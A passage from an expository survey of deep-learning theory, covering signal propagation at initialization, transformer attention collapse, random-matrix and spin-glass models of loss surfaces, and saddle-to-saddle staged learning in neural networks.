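The tanh activation function flattens large values, so signals shrink even if the weight matrices preserve length. Larger weights can compensate. Saxe and colleagues multiplied orthogonal weight matrices by a constant g, the gain, in networks with tanh units and no biases. Activity dies out with depth if g is below 1, but settles at a level above zero if g is above 1, however deep the network.

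They computed the singular values of the Jacobian for a tanh network with 100 layers of 1,000 units. At a gain of g = 1, a substantial share of the singular values stayed within a narrow range, even when the inputs were large enough to push the first layers far into the flat parts of tanh. At smaller gains they were extremely small. At g = 1.1 they were more spread out, but much less so than in a linear network with Gaussian weights.

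Their equation for the activity helps explain why g = 1 works. For small signals, each layer changes the variance q of the activity to about q − 2q², so the variance after l layers is about 1/(2l). After 100 layers it is about 0.005, and a typical unit's activity is about 0.07, where tanh is almost a straight line. Most of the network therefore behaves like a product of orthogonal matrices.

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, put this on a general footing. They considered wide networks with any activation function σ, Gaussian weights of variance g²/N and random biases. The size of the activity typically settles within about four layers. From then on, the network multiplies the squared distance between two nearby inputs at each layer by

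χ = g² × average of σ′(h)²,

where h is the total input to a unit and the average runs over the units of a layer. If χ is below 1, nearby inputs converge as they pass through the network, and Poole and colleagues call it ordered. If χ is above 1, nearby inputs move apart, and the network is chaotic. The settings of weight and bias variance at which χ = 1 form the edge of chaos.

Poole and colleagues mainly studied what random networks can compute. They sent a circle of inputs through random tanh networks. The circle contracted when the weights were small and became more tangled with each layer when they were large. They proved that the curvature of the functions these networks compute grows exponentially with depth in the chaotic phase, and that no shallow network can compute these functions efficiently.

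Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) showed in *Deep Information Propagation* that the squared length of the error signal is also multiplied by χ at each layer as it travels backward. Gradients therefore vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase. Measurements on an untrained network with 240 layers of 300 units showed this exponential decay and growth over many orders of magnitude.

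They also calculated how deep the network can be before its last layer retains no information about how similar two inputs were. The correlation between the inputs approaches a fixed value, and the remaining difference shrinks with layer number l as e^(−l/ξ), where ξ is a depth scale. In the ordered phase, ξ = 1/|ln χ|, which is about 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9 and about 99.5 for χ = 0.99. At the edge of chaos, ξ is infinite.

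To test whether this limits training, they trained networks with 10 to 300 layers and a range of weight variances on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks learned if they were no deeper than about 6ξ, which is 57 layers for χ = 0.9 and nearly 600 for χ = 0.99. The limit did not visibly depend on the data set, the optimiser or the length of training. They could not explain the factor of six.

A further experiment separated two possible causes, the size of the gradients and the correlation between inputs. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, makes even identical inputs diverge as they pass through the network. This removes the edge of chaos, but the gradients can still keep a stable size. Dropping just 1% of the units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, as the depth scale for correlations predicted.

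These experiments measured only whether networks could learn the training examples. The networks that did so reached 98% accuracy on new MNIST images but only 55% on CIFAR-10.

### Isometry with activation functions

At the edge of chaos, the average squared singular value of the Jacobian is 1, but the spread can still be large. Pennington and colleagues calculated this spread for ReLU and for hard tanh, a function that equals its input between −1 and 1 and is flat outside that range. With both functions, each unit has a slope of 1 or 0. Let p be the fraction of units with slope 1.

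| Network at the edge of chaos | Variance of squared singular values after L layers | For L = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| linear, orthogonal weights | 0 | 0 |
| linear, Gaussian weights | L | 200 |
| ReLU, orthogonal weights | L | 200 |
| ReLU, Gaussian weights | 2L | 400 |
| hard tanh, orthogonal weights, p = 0.995 | L(1 − p)/p | 1 |
| hard tanh, Gaussian weights, p = 0.995 | L/p | 201 |

A ReLU unit is off for half of all random inputs, whatever the size of the weights, so p is ½ and orthogonal ReLU networks are no better than linear Gaussian ones. Hard tanh units can have p close to 1 if their inputs are small, and p = 0.995 requires inputs with a standard deviation of about 0.36. So dynamical isometry requires orthogonal weights and activation functions that are nearly linear at the start of training.

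Pennington and colleagues then trained networks with 200 layers of 400 units on CIFAR-10. They compared tanh with g² = 1.05, tanh with g² = 2, and ReLU with g² = 2, each with Gaussian and with orthogonal weights, and chose the biases to put every network at the edge of chaos. The orthogonal tanh network with g² = 1.05 learned fastest, several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks. As the theory predicts, orthogonal weights made a large difference only for tanh with g² = 1.05, where the choice between Gaussian and orthogonal weights mattered much more than the choice among four optimisers.

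The number of training steps that orthogonal tanh networks needed grew like the square root of depth, while orthogonal linear networks took the same time at any depth. Isometry persisted for some time into training, and it lasted longest when the inputs to the units started small but not vanishingly small. Networks that started this way also learned fastest and were the most accurate on new images, even though they were not the most isometric at the start. The state of a network at the first step is therefore an imperfect guide even to training speed.

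Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, extended the method to convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. They derived the conditions under which the whole convolution is orthogonal, and trained plain networks of 10,000 layers or more that were initialized this way.

### Residual connections and normalisation

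The 10,000-layer result shows that plain networks can be trained at great depth. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that engineers could already reach such depths with residual connections and batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity using its average and spread over a batch of examples, but they asked whether these devices are necessary. For plain feedforward networks, initialising at the edge of chaos is necessary but not sufficient for the best trainability, according to *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023).

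Researchers disagree about how much this work has influenced practice. Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, present it as an example of how statistical mechanics can guide engineering decisions. Simon and colleagues write that theory plays little role in everyday deep learning.

The default initialization of a common image classifier supports the second view. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) uses a standard vision transformer, which is built from the same kind of blocks as large language models. Its vectors have 768 entries, and its weights start with a standard deviation of 0.02, so their variance is 0.0004. This is less than a third of the 1/768 that would preserve the vectors' lengths. A plain stack of 24 square matrices with such weights would shrink squared lengths by a factor of about 2 × 10¹².

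The transformer trains anyway because of its architecture. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the signal can pass even if the layer contributes little. Layer normalisation rescales each vector to a fixed length before it enters a layer, so every block adds about the same amount of variance to the running signal. After b blocks the variance is proportional to b, and the next block increases it by only about 1/b of its current value.

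The average squared singular value therefore grows by a factor of about 1 + ζ/b at block b, and by about B^ζ over B blocks. Alekseev derives ζ from the weight variances and shows that it can't exceed 1. For the default weights, ζ = ⅔, so the growth is about 5-fold over 12 blocks and 25-fold over 128. If the growth were instead a constant 10% per block, it would be about 200,000-fold over 128 blocks. The growth follows a power law for any starting variance, so engineers don't have to tune the weights to the edge of chaos.

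The theory is still useful when engineers change the architecture. Some recent designs replace layer normalisation with a fixed S-shaped function, such as tanh(αh) or the similar erf(αh), where α is a trainable number. Alekseev calculated that squared gradients in these designs grow roughly like the exponential of the square root of depth, faster than any power law. In tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the erf version trained more slowly as depth increased and eventually failed. The standard version trained about equally well at every depth tested, and with starting weights up to four times as large.

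A smaller starting α reduced the growth of the gradients and allowed deeper networks to train. But α = 0.1, which gave more stable signals, slowed training substantially. Most settings were run only once, for 10 to 20 passes through the data, so the results show where training breaks down early on but little about final accuracy.

### Attention in transformers

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of text, and represents each one by a vector. An attention layer multiplies these vectors by a weight matrix, then replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of the results. It computes a score for every pair of tokens using two other matrices, the query and key weights, and converts each token's scores into positive averaging weights that add up to 1. Unlike a plain network, a transformer must also preserve the differences between tokens as the signal passes through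 its layers.

Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, showed that random attention layers can destroy this information in two ways. In rank collapse, the query and key weights start small, so all the scores are nearly equal and every token receives the same average. In entropy collapse, which makes training unstable, these weights start large, so each token attends almost entirely to a few others, determined by chance.

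Scores in an untrained transformer are random, and their conversion into averaging weights has the same mathematical form as the random energy model, a simple physics model of disordered materials. Giorlandino and Goldt used this to locate the boundary between the two regimes. If the scores have a standard deviation of β√(ln T) for a sequence of T tokens, and the tokens' vectors start out perpendicular and normalised, the boundary for very long sequences is at β = √2. At twice that value, the squares of a token's averaging weights add up to ½ on average, as if it attended equally to just two tokens, however long the sequence. In sequences of realistic length, the transition is gradual and starts at about half the boundary value.

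Residual connections can't prevent entropy collapse, so the query and key weights have to start small. Rank collapse then remains a danger, and the position of the normalisation matters. Suppose attention averages uniformly, the residual connection adds the unchanged input, and normalisation comes afterwards. If the other layers are left out, the equations of Giorlandino and Goldt imply that each attention layer changes the cosine similarity between tokens from ρ to 2ρ/(1 + ρ), which doubles the ratio ρ/(1 − ρ). A similarity of 0.01 rises to 0.56 after 7 layers and 0.994 after 14, and after 60 layers it is within about one part in 10¹⁶ of 1. If normalisation comes before the attention layer instead, the similarity after 60 layers is 0.98. With normalisation afterwards but a residual path five times as strong, it is still below 0.1 after 60 layers.

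Giorlandino and Goldt used the full equations, which include the other layers, to predict which initializations would be trainable in a 60-layer version of BERT, an early language model. They then trained the model on a collection of short stories from two initializations in each regime. As predicted, training failed for all the initializations in the rank-collapse and entropy-collapse regimes.

Their calculation of the gradients also shows that a theory of initialization can stop holding after one update. In the recommended regime of small query and key weights, the gradients for those weights vanish as the sequence gets longer. The weights can still start to learn after the first update, because the tokens' vectors receive gradients through the residual connections from the first step, and updating these vectors breaks the symmetric arrangement on which the calculation relies.

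## Random functions as models of the loss surface

The random matrices of an untrained network describe the loss surface only near the starting point. To describe the rest, physicists and mathematicians replace the loss with a function drawn at random and calculate what its critical points are typically like. In many dimensions, almost all the critical points are saddle points, and the minima have low values. Applying this result to networks requires assumptions that real networks don't meet.

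### Coin flips and repelling eigenvalues

If the signs of the ten curvatures at a critical point were independent coin flips, all ten would be positive, as a minimum requires, once in 1,024 cases. With a thousand curvatures, all would be positive once in about 10³⁰¹ cases.

The eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix aren't independent, though. A matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, c) has eigenvalues that differ by √((a − c)² + 4b²). They are equal only if a = c and b = 0, so close pairs are rare, an effect called eigenvalue repulsion. If the entries are Gaussian with mean zero, and b has half the variance of a and c, both eigenvalues are positive in 14.6% of cases, compared with 25% if they were independent.

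Matrices of this kind form the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble. When they are large, their eigenvalues spread over a range centred on zero, with a density shaped like a semicircle. For all the eigenvalues to be positive, they must fit into half of that range, even though every pair repels each other. An N × N matrix has about N²/2 such pairs, and David Dean and Satya Majumdar calculated in 2006 that the probability of all the eigenvalues being positive falls like e^(−0.27N²). For ten directions, it is less than one in a trillion.

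This would make minima almost impossible, but the Hessian of a random function doesn't belong to the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble. To find out how rare minima are, we have to count them.

### The Kac–Rice formula

The Kac–Rice formula gives the expected number of critical points of a random function. In one dimension, it multiplies the probability density of a zero slope by the average absolute curvature where the slope is zero. The curvature factor is needed because the slope stays close to zero over a longer stretch around a gentle minimum than around a sharp one. Without it, the formula would overcount gentle minima relative to sharp ones.

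The function a cos x + b sin x, with a and b drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, is a simple test of the method for counting critical points. Its slope and curvature at any point are also independent standard Gaussians. The density of the slope at zero is 1/√(2π), or 0.399, and the average absolute curvature is √(2/π), or 0.798. Their product, 1/π, is the expected number of critical points per unit length, which gives two over a full period of 2π. This is correct, because every such curve has one maximum and one minimum per period.

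In N dimensions, the gradient replaces the slope, and the absolute value of the Hessian's determinant (the product of its eigenvalues) replaces the curvature. Restricting the average to Hessians whose eigenvalues are all positive counts only the minima.

### Loss and index in a random landscape

Bray and Dean (2006), in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, applied the formula to a random function that has a Gaussian value at every point of a large box. Nearby points have similar values, and the correlation between two values depends only on the distance between the points. The diagonal entries of the function's Hessian share a common random part, so the Hessian is a matrix from the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble plus one random number times the identity matrix. That number moves all the eigenvalues by the same amount, so the semicircle can shift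 while the gaps between eigenvalues stay the same.

At a random point, a shift large enough to make every eigenvalue positive has a probability of about e^(−2N). Among critical points, the determinant in the Kac–Rice formula raises the share of minima to about e^(−N), or roughly one in 22,000 for N = 10. Treating the signs of the eigenvalues as independent coin flips therefore gives a better estimate of how rare minima are here than the plain random matrix does, even though eigenvalues repel each other.

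The shift also depends on the height of the function. Where the function is low, it tends to curve back up towards its average, so the semicircle moves to the right and fewer eigenvalues are negative. Bray and Dean calculate the depth below the average at which the whole semicircle becomes positive. Below this threshold, nearly all critical points are minima.

| Depth below the average, as a share of the threshold depth | Typical index |
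|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 0.06% |
| 100% | 0% |

Near the threshold, the index of a critical point grows with the 3/2 power of its height above the threshold. At a given height, critical points whose index differs clearly from the typical value are exponentially rare.

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) found in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that the index rises with the loss in small networks, and concluded that nearly all local minima are about as good as the global one. The calculation supports only the weaker claim that most minima lie at nearly the same height, which doesn't depend on the size of the box. The lowest minimum gets deeper as the box grows, so it can be much lower than a typical one.

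Fyodorov and Williams (2007), in *Replica Symmetry Breaking Condition Exposed by Random Matrix Calculation of Landscape Complexity*, studied a random function added to a bowl, ½μ|x|². Weight decay adds the same kind of term to a network's loss. The expected numbers of critical points and minima grow exponentially with the dimension N only when the steepness μ is below a critical value. At half that value, the expected number of critical points grows like e^(0.32N), and a typical one has an index of 20%. At nine tenths, it grows like e^(0.01N), and the typical index is 1.9%. So when the bowl is only slightly shallower than the critical steepness, a typical saddle curves downward in only a small fraction of directions.

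### Neural networks as spin glasses

None of these functions come from a network. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tried to derive one from a ReLU network with a single output. They wrote the output as a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input value times the weights along it if all its units are on, and nothing otherwise. They then made seven assumptions:

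- Every input value is a draw from a Gaussian distribution.
- Every path has its own input value, independent of all the others.
- Every path is active with the same probability.
- Whether a path is active doesn't depend on the inputs.
- The weights are redundant, so a network with far fewer distinct weights would make nearly the same predictions.
- The distinct weights are spread uniformly over the connections, so that every product of L weights appears about equally often.
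- The squares of the weights add up to a fixed number, which confines the weights to a sphere.

For the hinge loss, a common loss for classifiers, they also assume that chance alone decides whether an example contributes to the loss. Under these assumptions the loss is, up to constants,

Λ^(−(L−1)/2) Σ X_{i₁…i_L} w_{i₁} ⋯ w_{i_L},

where the X are independent Gaussian numbers, each index runs from 1 to Λ, and Λ is the L-th root of the number of paths. Physicists know this function as the spherical spin glass, a model of magnets whose atoms are irregularly aligned.

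A network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has a million paths. The model gives each path its own random input, although the network has only 100 inputs. The model also has Λ = 100 distinct weights instead of 20,100. Choromanska and colleagues support the assumption that most weights are redundant by citing experiments in which up to 95% of the weights could be predicted from the rest, but reducing 20,100 weights to 100 removes 99.5% of them.

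Mathematicians had already worked out the critical points of spin glasses. For L = 3 and Λ = 1,000, there are on the order of e³⁴⁷ critical points, of which about e¹³ are minima. The function averages zero, and its lowest value is about −1.657Λ. Nearly all critical points with only a few downward directions lie between that value and −1.633Λ. The only critical points at the bottom of this band are minima. Saddles with one downward direction appear from about −1.653Λ upwards, then saddles with two, and so on. Above the band, nearly every critical point has many downward directions.

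So if the model holds, any minimum is within about 1.5% of the best possible value. But the band widens with depth. For L = 10, the same formulas give a band from −2.14Λ to −1.90Λ, a gap of 11%.

Choromanska and colleagues compared the spin-glass model with networks trained on handwritten digits shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. They trained 1,000 networks at each of five widths, from 25 to 500 hidden units, and the final test losses varied less among wider networks. Simulated spin glasses behaved similarly, but only qualitatively, and the researchers rescaled the losses before comparing them. The networks also had only one hidden layer (L = 2). In that case the spin glass is a quadratic function on a sphere, whose only minima are two opposite points with the same value. The experiment therefore couldn't test the band of many minima that the theory predicts for deeper networks.

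The paper states that the connection "relies on a number of possibly unrealistic assumptions". The claim that gradient descent ends in the band is a conjecture. In the follow-up *Open Problem*, Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015) asked whether some of the assumptions could be dropped. Kawaguchi reports that they singled out two as unrealistic, that every path has its own input and that whether a path is active doesn't depend on the inputs. Kawaguchi also points out that neither the targets nor the activation function appears in the final formula. The model therefore predicts the same loss surface whether the labels are right or random.

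Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, extended the derivation beyond ReLU to test how robust the approach is. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), researchers have more recently stopped trying to derive spin glasses from networks and instead use spin glasses as test cases for gradient descent in many dimensions.

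### Splitting the Hessian

Pennington and Bahri (2017), in *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory*, kept more of the network's structure. For squared error, the Hessian is the sum of the Gauss–Newton matrix G and the residual matrix R. If r is the error on one example, differentiating ½r² twice gives a product of two first derivatives of r plus r times a second derivative of r. Averaged over the examples, the first term gives G and the second gives R.

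In the two-weight example with loss ½(1 − vw)², G has rows (w², vw) and (vw, v²), and R has zeros on the diagonal and −(1 − vw) off it. At the origin, G is zero and the saddle's eigenvalues, +1 and −1, come from R. On the curve vw = 1, R is zero and the Hessian equals G.

G never has negative eigenvalues, so all downward curvature comes from R, which is weighted by the errors. This is true of any network trained with squared error and doesn't depend on any assumption of randomness. It explains why the index should tend to fall with the loss, and why a point with zero loss can't be a saddle.

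Pennington and Bahri assume that the data and the weights are independent and Gaussian. They model G as a Gaussian matrix multiplied by its own transpose, and R as a random symmetric matrix with entries whose size is set by the loss. They also assume that the eigenvectors of G and R are unrelated, which lets them use free probability to calculate the spectrum of G + R.

The index then depends only on the loss and on φ, the number of weights divided by the number of data points. Below a threshold loss, all critical points are minima. Just above it, the index grows with the 3/2 power of the loss's distance from the threshold, as in Bray and Dean's model. Simulations supported this power law. If the average eigenvalue of G is 1, the threshold is 0.125 when φ is close to 0, about 0.011 when φ = ½, and 0 when φ = 1. At φ = 1 the smallest eigenvalues of G reach zero, so even small errors create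 some downward curvature. In the model, if a network has at least as many weights as data points, typical critical points with a loss above zero are therefore not minima.

In a memorisation task, Pennington and Bahri also found that the loss at the minima was close to ½(1 − φ)², but they had no explanation for this.

### Tests on real Hessians

In *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks*, Granziol (2020) compared these models with two image classifiers, VGG-16 and PreResNet-110, at the end of training on CIFAR-100. The Hessian spectra have a tall peak at zero, an asymmetric bulk and a few eigenvalues far outside it, so they look nothing like a semicircle. Such networks have around ten million weights, so small size can't explain the mismatch.

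The two parts of the Hessian don't match their random models either. When there are more weights than examples, the random model of G predicts many eigenvalues at exactly zero, then a gap, then a broad band. In VGG-16 there is no gap, and most of the remaining eigenvalues are close to zero. The residual matrix also has a sharp peak near zero instead of the predicted semicircle.

The mismatch matters because the spin-glass proof that critical points above the band have many downward directions relies on a property of the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble, in which the probability of a misplaced edge eigenvalue falls like e^(−CN²). Granziol points out that this guarantee weakens for other random matrices, even those with the same semicircle, and fails if there are large outliers. A real loss surface could still have a layered structure, but this proof gives no reason to expect it.

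Granziol found that two other families of random matrices fit the measured spectra better, namely products of random matrices and matrices with many entries set to zero. Both produce the peak at zero.

Repulsion between neighbouring eigenvalues does occur in real networks, however. Baskerville, Granziol and Keating (2021), in *Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning*, rescaled the spectra so that the average distance between neighbouring eigenvalues was 1. The probability density of a distance s is then very close to (πs/2)e^(−πs²/4) for random symmetric matrices, and is e^(−s) for independent eigenvalues. Distances below 0.1 should make up 0.8% of the total for random symmetric matrices and 9.5% for independent eigenvalues.

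They computed complete Hessians for small networks, the largest with 20,060 weights, on handwritten digits, photographs and bicycle-rental data. The distances closely matched the random-matrix formula in both trained and untrained networks. They first had to remove eigenvalues indistinguishable from zero, which made up 29 to 40% of the spectrum in one network.

This agreement provides little information about saddle points, because the formula holds for a wide range of symmetric matrices with very different spectra. One matching model was logistic regression, whose loss is convex and has no saddle points. In *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory* (2022), Baskerville, Keating and colleagues therefore built a more realistic model of the Hessian that relies on these local statistics.

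### Counting minima in learning problems

Newer work applies the Kac–Rice formula to a loss computed from random data, which includes the targets. This is harder because the loss isn't a Gaussian random function of the weights, even when the inputs are Gaussian. *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension* (Asgari, Montanari and Saeed, 2026; first posted in 2025) gets around this by constructing a larger Gaussian process whose zeros correspond to the minima.

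Their theorem gives an upper bound on the expected number of minima with given properties, such as a given training loss or distance from the true weights. It applies when the number of examples n and the number of inputs d grow in proportion. If the bound for some property is e^(−cn), the probability that a minimum with that property exists is also at most e^(−cn). A bound that grows with n is less informative. Suppose one data set in eⁿ has e²ⁿ minima and the others have none. The expected number is then eⁿ, but a typical data set has no minima.

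The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, a fixed number of hidden units and fixed output weights, as well as simpler models such as logistic regression. The inputs must be Gaussian and the loss must be smooth, which excludes ReLU. The theorem also leaves out minima where certain matrices are nearly singular. Asgari and colleagues analyse the bound in detail only for convex losses, where they show that it correctly locates the single minimum.

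In *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, Montanari and Saeed (2026) extended the analysis to non-convex losses, but only for models that depend on a single weighted sum of the inputs, like a single neuron. They give conditions under which all minima have the same training loss and the same error in the weights, up to differences that vanish as n and d grow. If the loss averaged over all possible data has only one minimum, these conditions typically hold when n/d is a sufficiently large constant. Earlier general results needed n to grow like d log d.

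They tested this on robust regression with Tukey's loss, which levels off for large errors so that outliers have little influence. For each of 30 data sets with 200 inputs, they ran gradient descent from 30 random starts. Above a certain ratio n/d, all the runs reached the same minimum, and below it they ended at different points. The runs reached the same minimum even at some ratios lower than the theorem guarantees. They also give a conjecture for the exact threshold.

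These results explain why the loss surface is well behaved when there are more examples than weights, but not why networks with more weights than examples also train well. No comparable theorem covers networks with several trained layers.

### Typical critical points and the path of training

Counting critical points gives each one equal weight, which is misleading for networks. Reordering the units of a hidden layer doesn't change what the network computes, so a critical point in which 100 hidden units all differ has about 10¹⁵⁸ copies. A critical point whose units are all identical has no copies, but it may lie closer to where training starts.

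Bray and Dean raised a similar concern about simulations of glass-forming liquids, in which the index rises linearly with the energy instead of following the 3/2 power law. This may be because real liquids have a different landscape, or because the simulations search for critical points near states that the liquid has already settled into, while the formula counts all critical points equally.

In a deep linear network, training may come near only a few of the loss surface's critical points. With ten different singular values, there are 1,024 combinations of learned and missing modes. A run that starts from small weights learns the modes in order of strength, so it comes near at most 11 of these combinations: ten saddles, one for each number of learned modes from zero to nine, and then the global minimum.

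## Learning in stages: tests on nonlinear networks

A deep linear network that starts from small weights learns its modes one after another, with a plateau before each. *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* proves that, for well-behaved inputs, a simple linear model approximates the early training of a two-layer nonlinear network. Agreement early in training is therefore weak evidence that a nonlinear network learns like a deep linear one. A better test is how networks with activation functions, convolutions or attention behave after the first plateau.

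### Small networks inside large ones

Nonlinear networks have no modes in the sense used so far, but many of their saddles correspond to smaller networks. Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari showed in 2000 that every critical point of a narrow network reappears in wider ones. Take a network with two weight matrices at a critical point, copy one hidden unit, and divide its outgoing weights between the two units, say 30% to the copy and 70% to the original. The outputs don't change. The gradient of an outgoing weight depends only on the unit's activity and the errors, so it is still zero. The gradients of the incoming weights are 30% and 70% of what they were before, so they are zero too. If the activation function maps zero to zero, adding a unit whose weights are all zero also gives a critical point of the wider network.

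In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Zhang, Saxe and Latham extended the argument to convolutions and attention. The argument requires only that a layer's output be a sum over interchangeable units. These can be hidden neurons, convolutional kernels (small sets of weights applied at every position) or attention heads (attention computations that run in parallel). The paper also describes more ways to add a unit. In a ReLU network, the copy's incoming weights can be any positive multiple of the original's. In a linear network, the new unit can be any combination of the existing ones.

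The best solution of a narrow network is therefore a critical point of every wider network of the same type. In a deep linear network, this point is a saddle whenever the wider network can reach a lower loss. In other networks, it is a saddle under mild conditions but can also be a local minimum. These results don't show that training comes near these points.

### Weight patterns that training preserves

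Under gradient flow, hidden units that start identical stay identical, and Zhang and colleagues proved similar rules for other patterns. If the activation function maps zero to zero, a unit's weights stay at zero if they are all zero. In a ReLU network, if two units' weights are proportional, they stay proportional. In a linear network, any linear relation between the units' weights continues to hold.

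Each such relation makes the network act as if it had one unit fewer. Suppose every incoming and outgoing weight of one ReLU unit is twice the corresponding weight of another. The larger unit then contributes four times as much to the output, so a single unit with the smaller unit's incoming weights and five times its outgoing weights could replace both.

Suppose a wide network sits at a saddle where it acts like a network with one unit, and a small push breaks exactly one relation. Gradient flow can't break the remaining relations, so the network acts like one with two units until it reaches a new critical point, where another push can add a third unit. Training would then find increasingly complex solutions, with more modes in a linear network, more kinks in the output of a ReLU network, more kernels in a convolutional network, and more heads in an attention network.

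Zhang and colleagues proved the results about critical points and preserved patterns for networks of any depth. But random starting weights don't match any of these patterns exactly. To explain why training should still stay close to them, they use approximate equations for networks with two weight matrices, an argument they describe as heuristic. According to their survey, mathematicians have proved the full sequence of saddles only for diagonal linear networks, where each input has its own pair of weights, in the limit as the starting weights approach zero.

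### Two causes of staged learning

In a linear network, the stages come from the data. Stronger modes grow faster, so all the hidden units align with the strongest mode together. If the weights start at size e, then when the strongest mode reaches order one, the next is still of order e^(1 − s₂/s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the singular values of the two modes. For e = 0.000001 and singular values of 3 and 1, this is 0.0001. If the second singular value is 2.7 instead, it is 0.25, and the stages overlap.

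Differences in the starting weights can also produce stages. In some networks, each unit's output is quadratic in its incoming weights. Examples are linear attention, which uses the raw scores between tokens as averaging weights, and networks that square each unit's input. A unit's early growth then roughly follows the growth law for three small layers, v′ = v², whose solution is v = 1/(1/v₀ − t). If two units start at 0.01 and 0.008, the second is still at 0.04 when the first reaches 1. With starts ten times smaller, it is at 0.004. One unit therefore grows large while the others are still small, even if nothing in the data favours it. Under the linear rule v′ = v, the ratio between the two units would stay at 0.8.

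Zhang and colleagues tested this distinction in simulations with three modes of relative strength 6, 3 and 2. Adding hidden units hardly changed the loss curves of linear networks, but adding heads to linear attention shortened its plateaus. With more heads, there are more random starting values and the largest lie closer together, so the first heads start growing quickly at more similar times. When all three modes were equally strong, the linear network learned them together after the initial plateau, whereas linear attention still learned in stages.

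Larger random starting weights shortened the plateaus. At intermediate sizes, the networks still learned roughly from simple to complex, but the steps were less visible. But a linear network that started from large weights containing only a few modes, plus a small perturbation, still learned in stages. Its loss fell exponentially at first and then went through plateaus. So for stages to appear, the weights have to start near a pattern that makes the network act like a narrower one, but not necessarily near a saddle.

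### Six architectures and pairs of digits

Zhang and colleagues then trained six types of network with two weight matrices or one attention layer: fully connected and convolutional networks, each in a linear and a ReLU version, a quadratic network and linear attention. Every task needed two effective units. The fully connected and convolutional networks had 50 units and starting weights of about 0.000001. The quadratic and attention networks had 10 units, because more would have made their plateaus very short, and starting weights of about 0.005. All six paused on a plateau where they acted as if they had one unit, and finished training acting as if they had two.

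These tasks were tiny, and the fully connected ReLU network had only two training examples. A more demanding test used pairs of MNIST digits, with 1,000 hidden units, random batches of 64 images and starting weights of about 0.000001. In both linear and ReLU networks, the loss dropped abruptly twice. Each drop coincided with the growth of one singular value of the first weight matrix, while the third singular value stayed close to zero.

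The linear theory also predicts the length of the second plateau from the data. The length is inversely proportional to the relevant singular value, which was 3.90 for telling 0 from 1 but only 1.38 for telling 3 from 5. The plateau should therefore last nearly three times as long for 3 and 5. It did last longer, and the durations for four pairs of digits roughly matched the theory.

Tanh networks are an exception. Their hidden units first turn towards the same direction, as in a linear network. But tanh units with proportional weights don't act like a single tanh unit, and training doesn't preserve the proportions, so the theory makes no predictions for these networks after the first drop in loss.

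Deeper networks also learned in stages in these simulations, but nobody knows which layers add a unit at each stage. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) studied the first escape, from the saddle at the origin. They proved that along the fastest route out, the largest singular value of layer l is at least l^(1/4) times as large as any other, a factor of 2 for the sixteenth layer. Deeper layers therefore tend towards a single mode. Bantzis and colleagues suggest that more modes appear at later saddles, but they haven't proved it.

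### Alternating gradient flows

A theory of stages should also predict what the network learns next, and when. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for two-layer networks with small starting weights. It divides the hidden units into dormant ones, whose weights are still tiny, and active ones.

A dormant unit's utility is the average, over the examples, of its output times the error that the active units leave. During a plateau, the dormant units turn towards directions of higher utility. They turn much faster than they grow, so the loss barely changes. Each dormant unit accumulates utility over time, and the first to reach a threshold set by its starting size becomes active. The active units then reduce the loss together until they reach a critical point. This changes the remaining error, and therefore the utility of the units that are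 still dormant, and the procedure starts again.

For linear networks, the procedure gives a formula for the loss at each plateau and the time of each drop, even if the inputs aren't whitened. The formula is a conjecture, but simulations agreed well with it. Kunin and colleagues' proof that the procedure matches gradient flow covers only diagonal linear networks with vanishing starting weights.

They also applied it to a nonlinear task, addition modulo 20, which is like adding hours on a 20-hour clock. A list of 20 numbers represented zero, and the same list shifted by k places represented k. The list was a sum of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network, which had 18 hidden units that square their input, had to produce the list for the sum of two numbers.

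The procedure predicts that the network learns the waves in order of strength, and that each one reduces the loss by its squared strength divided by 20. The loss should pause at 6.56, 1.56 and 0.31 before it reaches zero. The minimum waiting time for a wave scales with the inverse cube of its strength. Gradient descent closely followed the predicted sequence, but the example was designed to have a clear order. Earlier studies of modular addition mostly represented each number by a single 1 among zeros, which makes all the waves equally strong, so their strengths can't determine an order.

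Kunin and colleagues caution that practical loss curves are not always visibly stepwise and that their framework covers only two-layer networks.

### ReLU networks that take the fastest route

A ReLU network is linear for any fixed choice of which units are on. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, use this to solve the equations for its training exactly in small cases. They replace each ReLU with a gate that is open or closed for each example and doesn't depend on the weights. This gives a set of linear networks that share weights, and the equations for modes apply to each one. If the open gates match the units that are on in the ReLU network throughout training, the gated and ReLU networks have the same output at every step.

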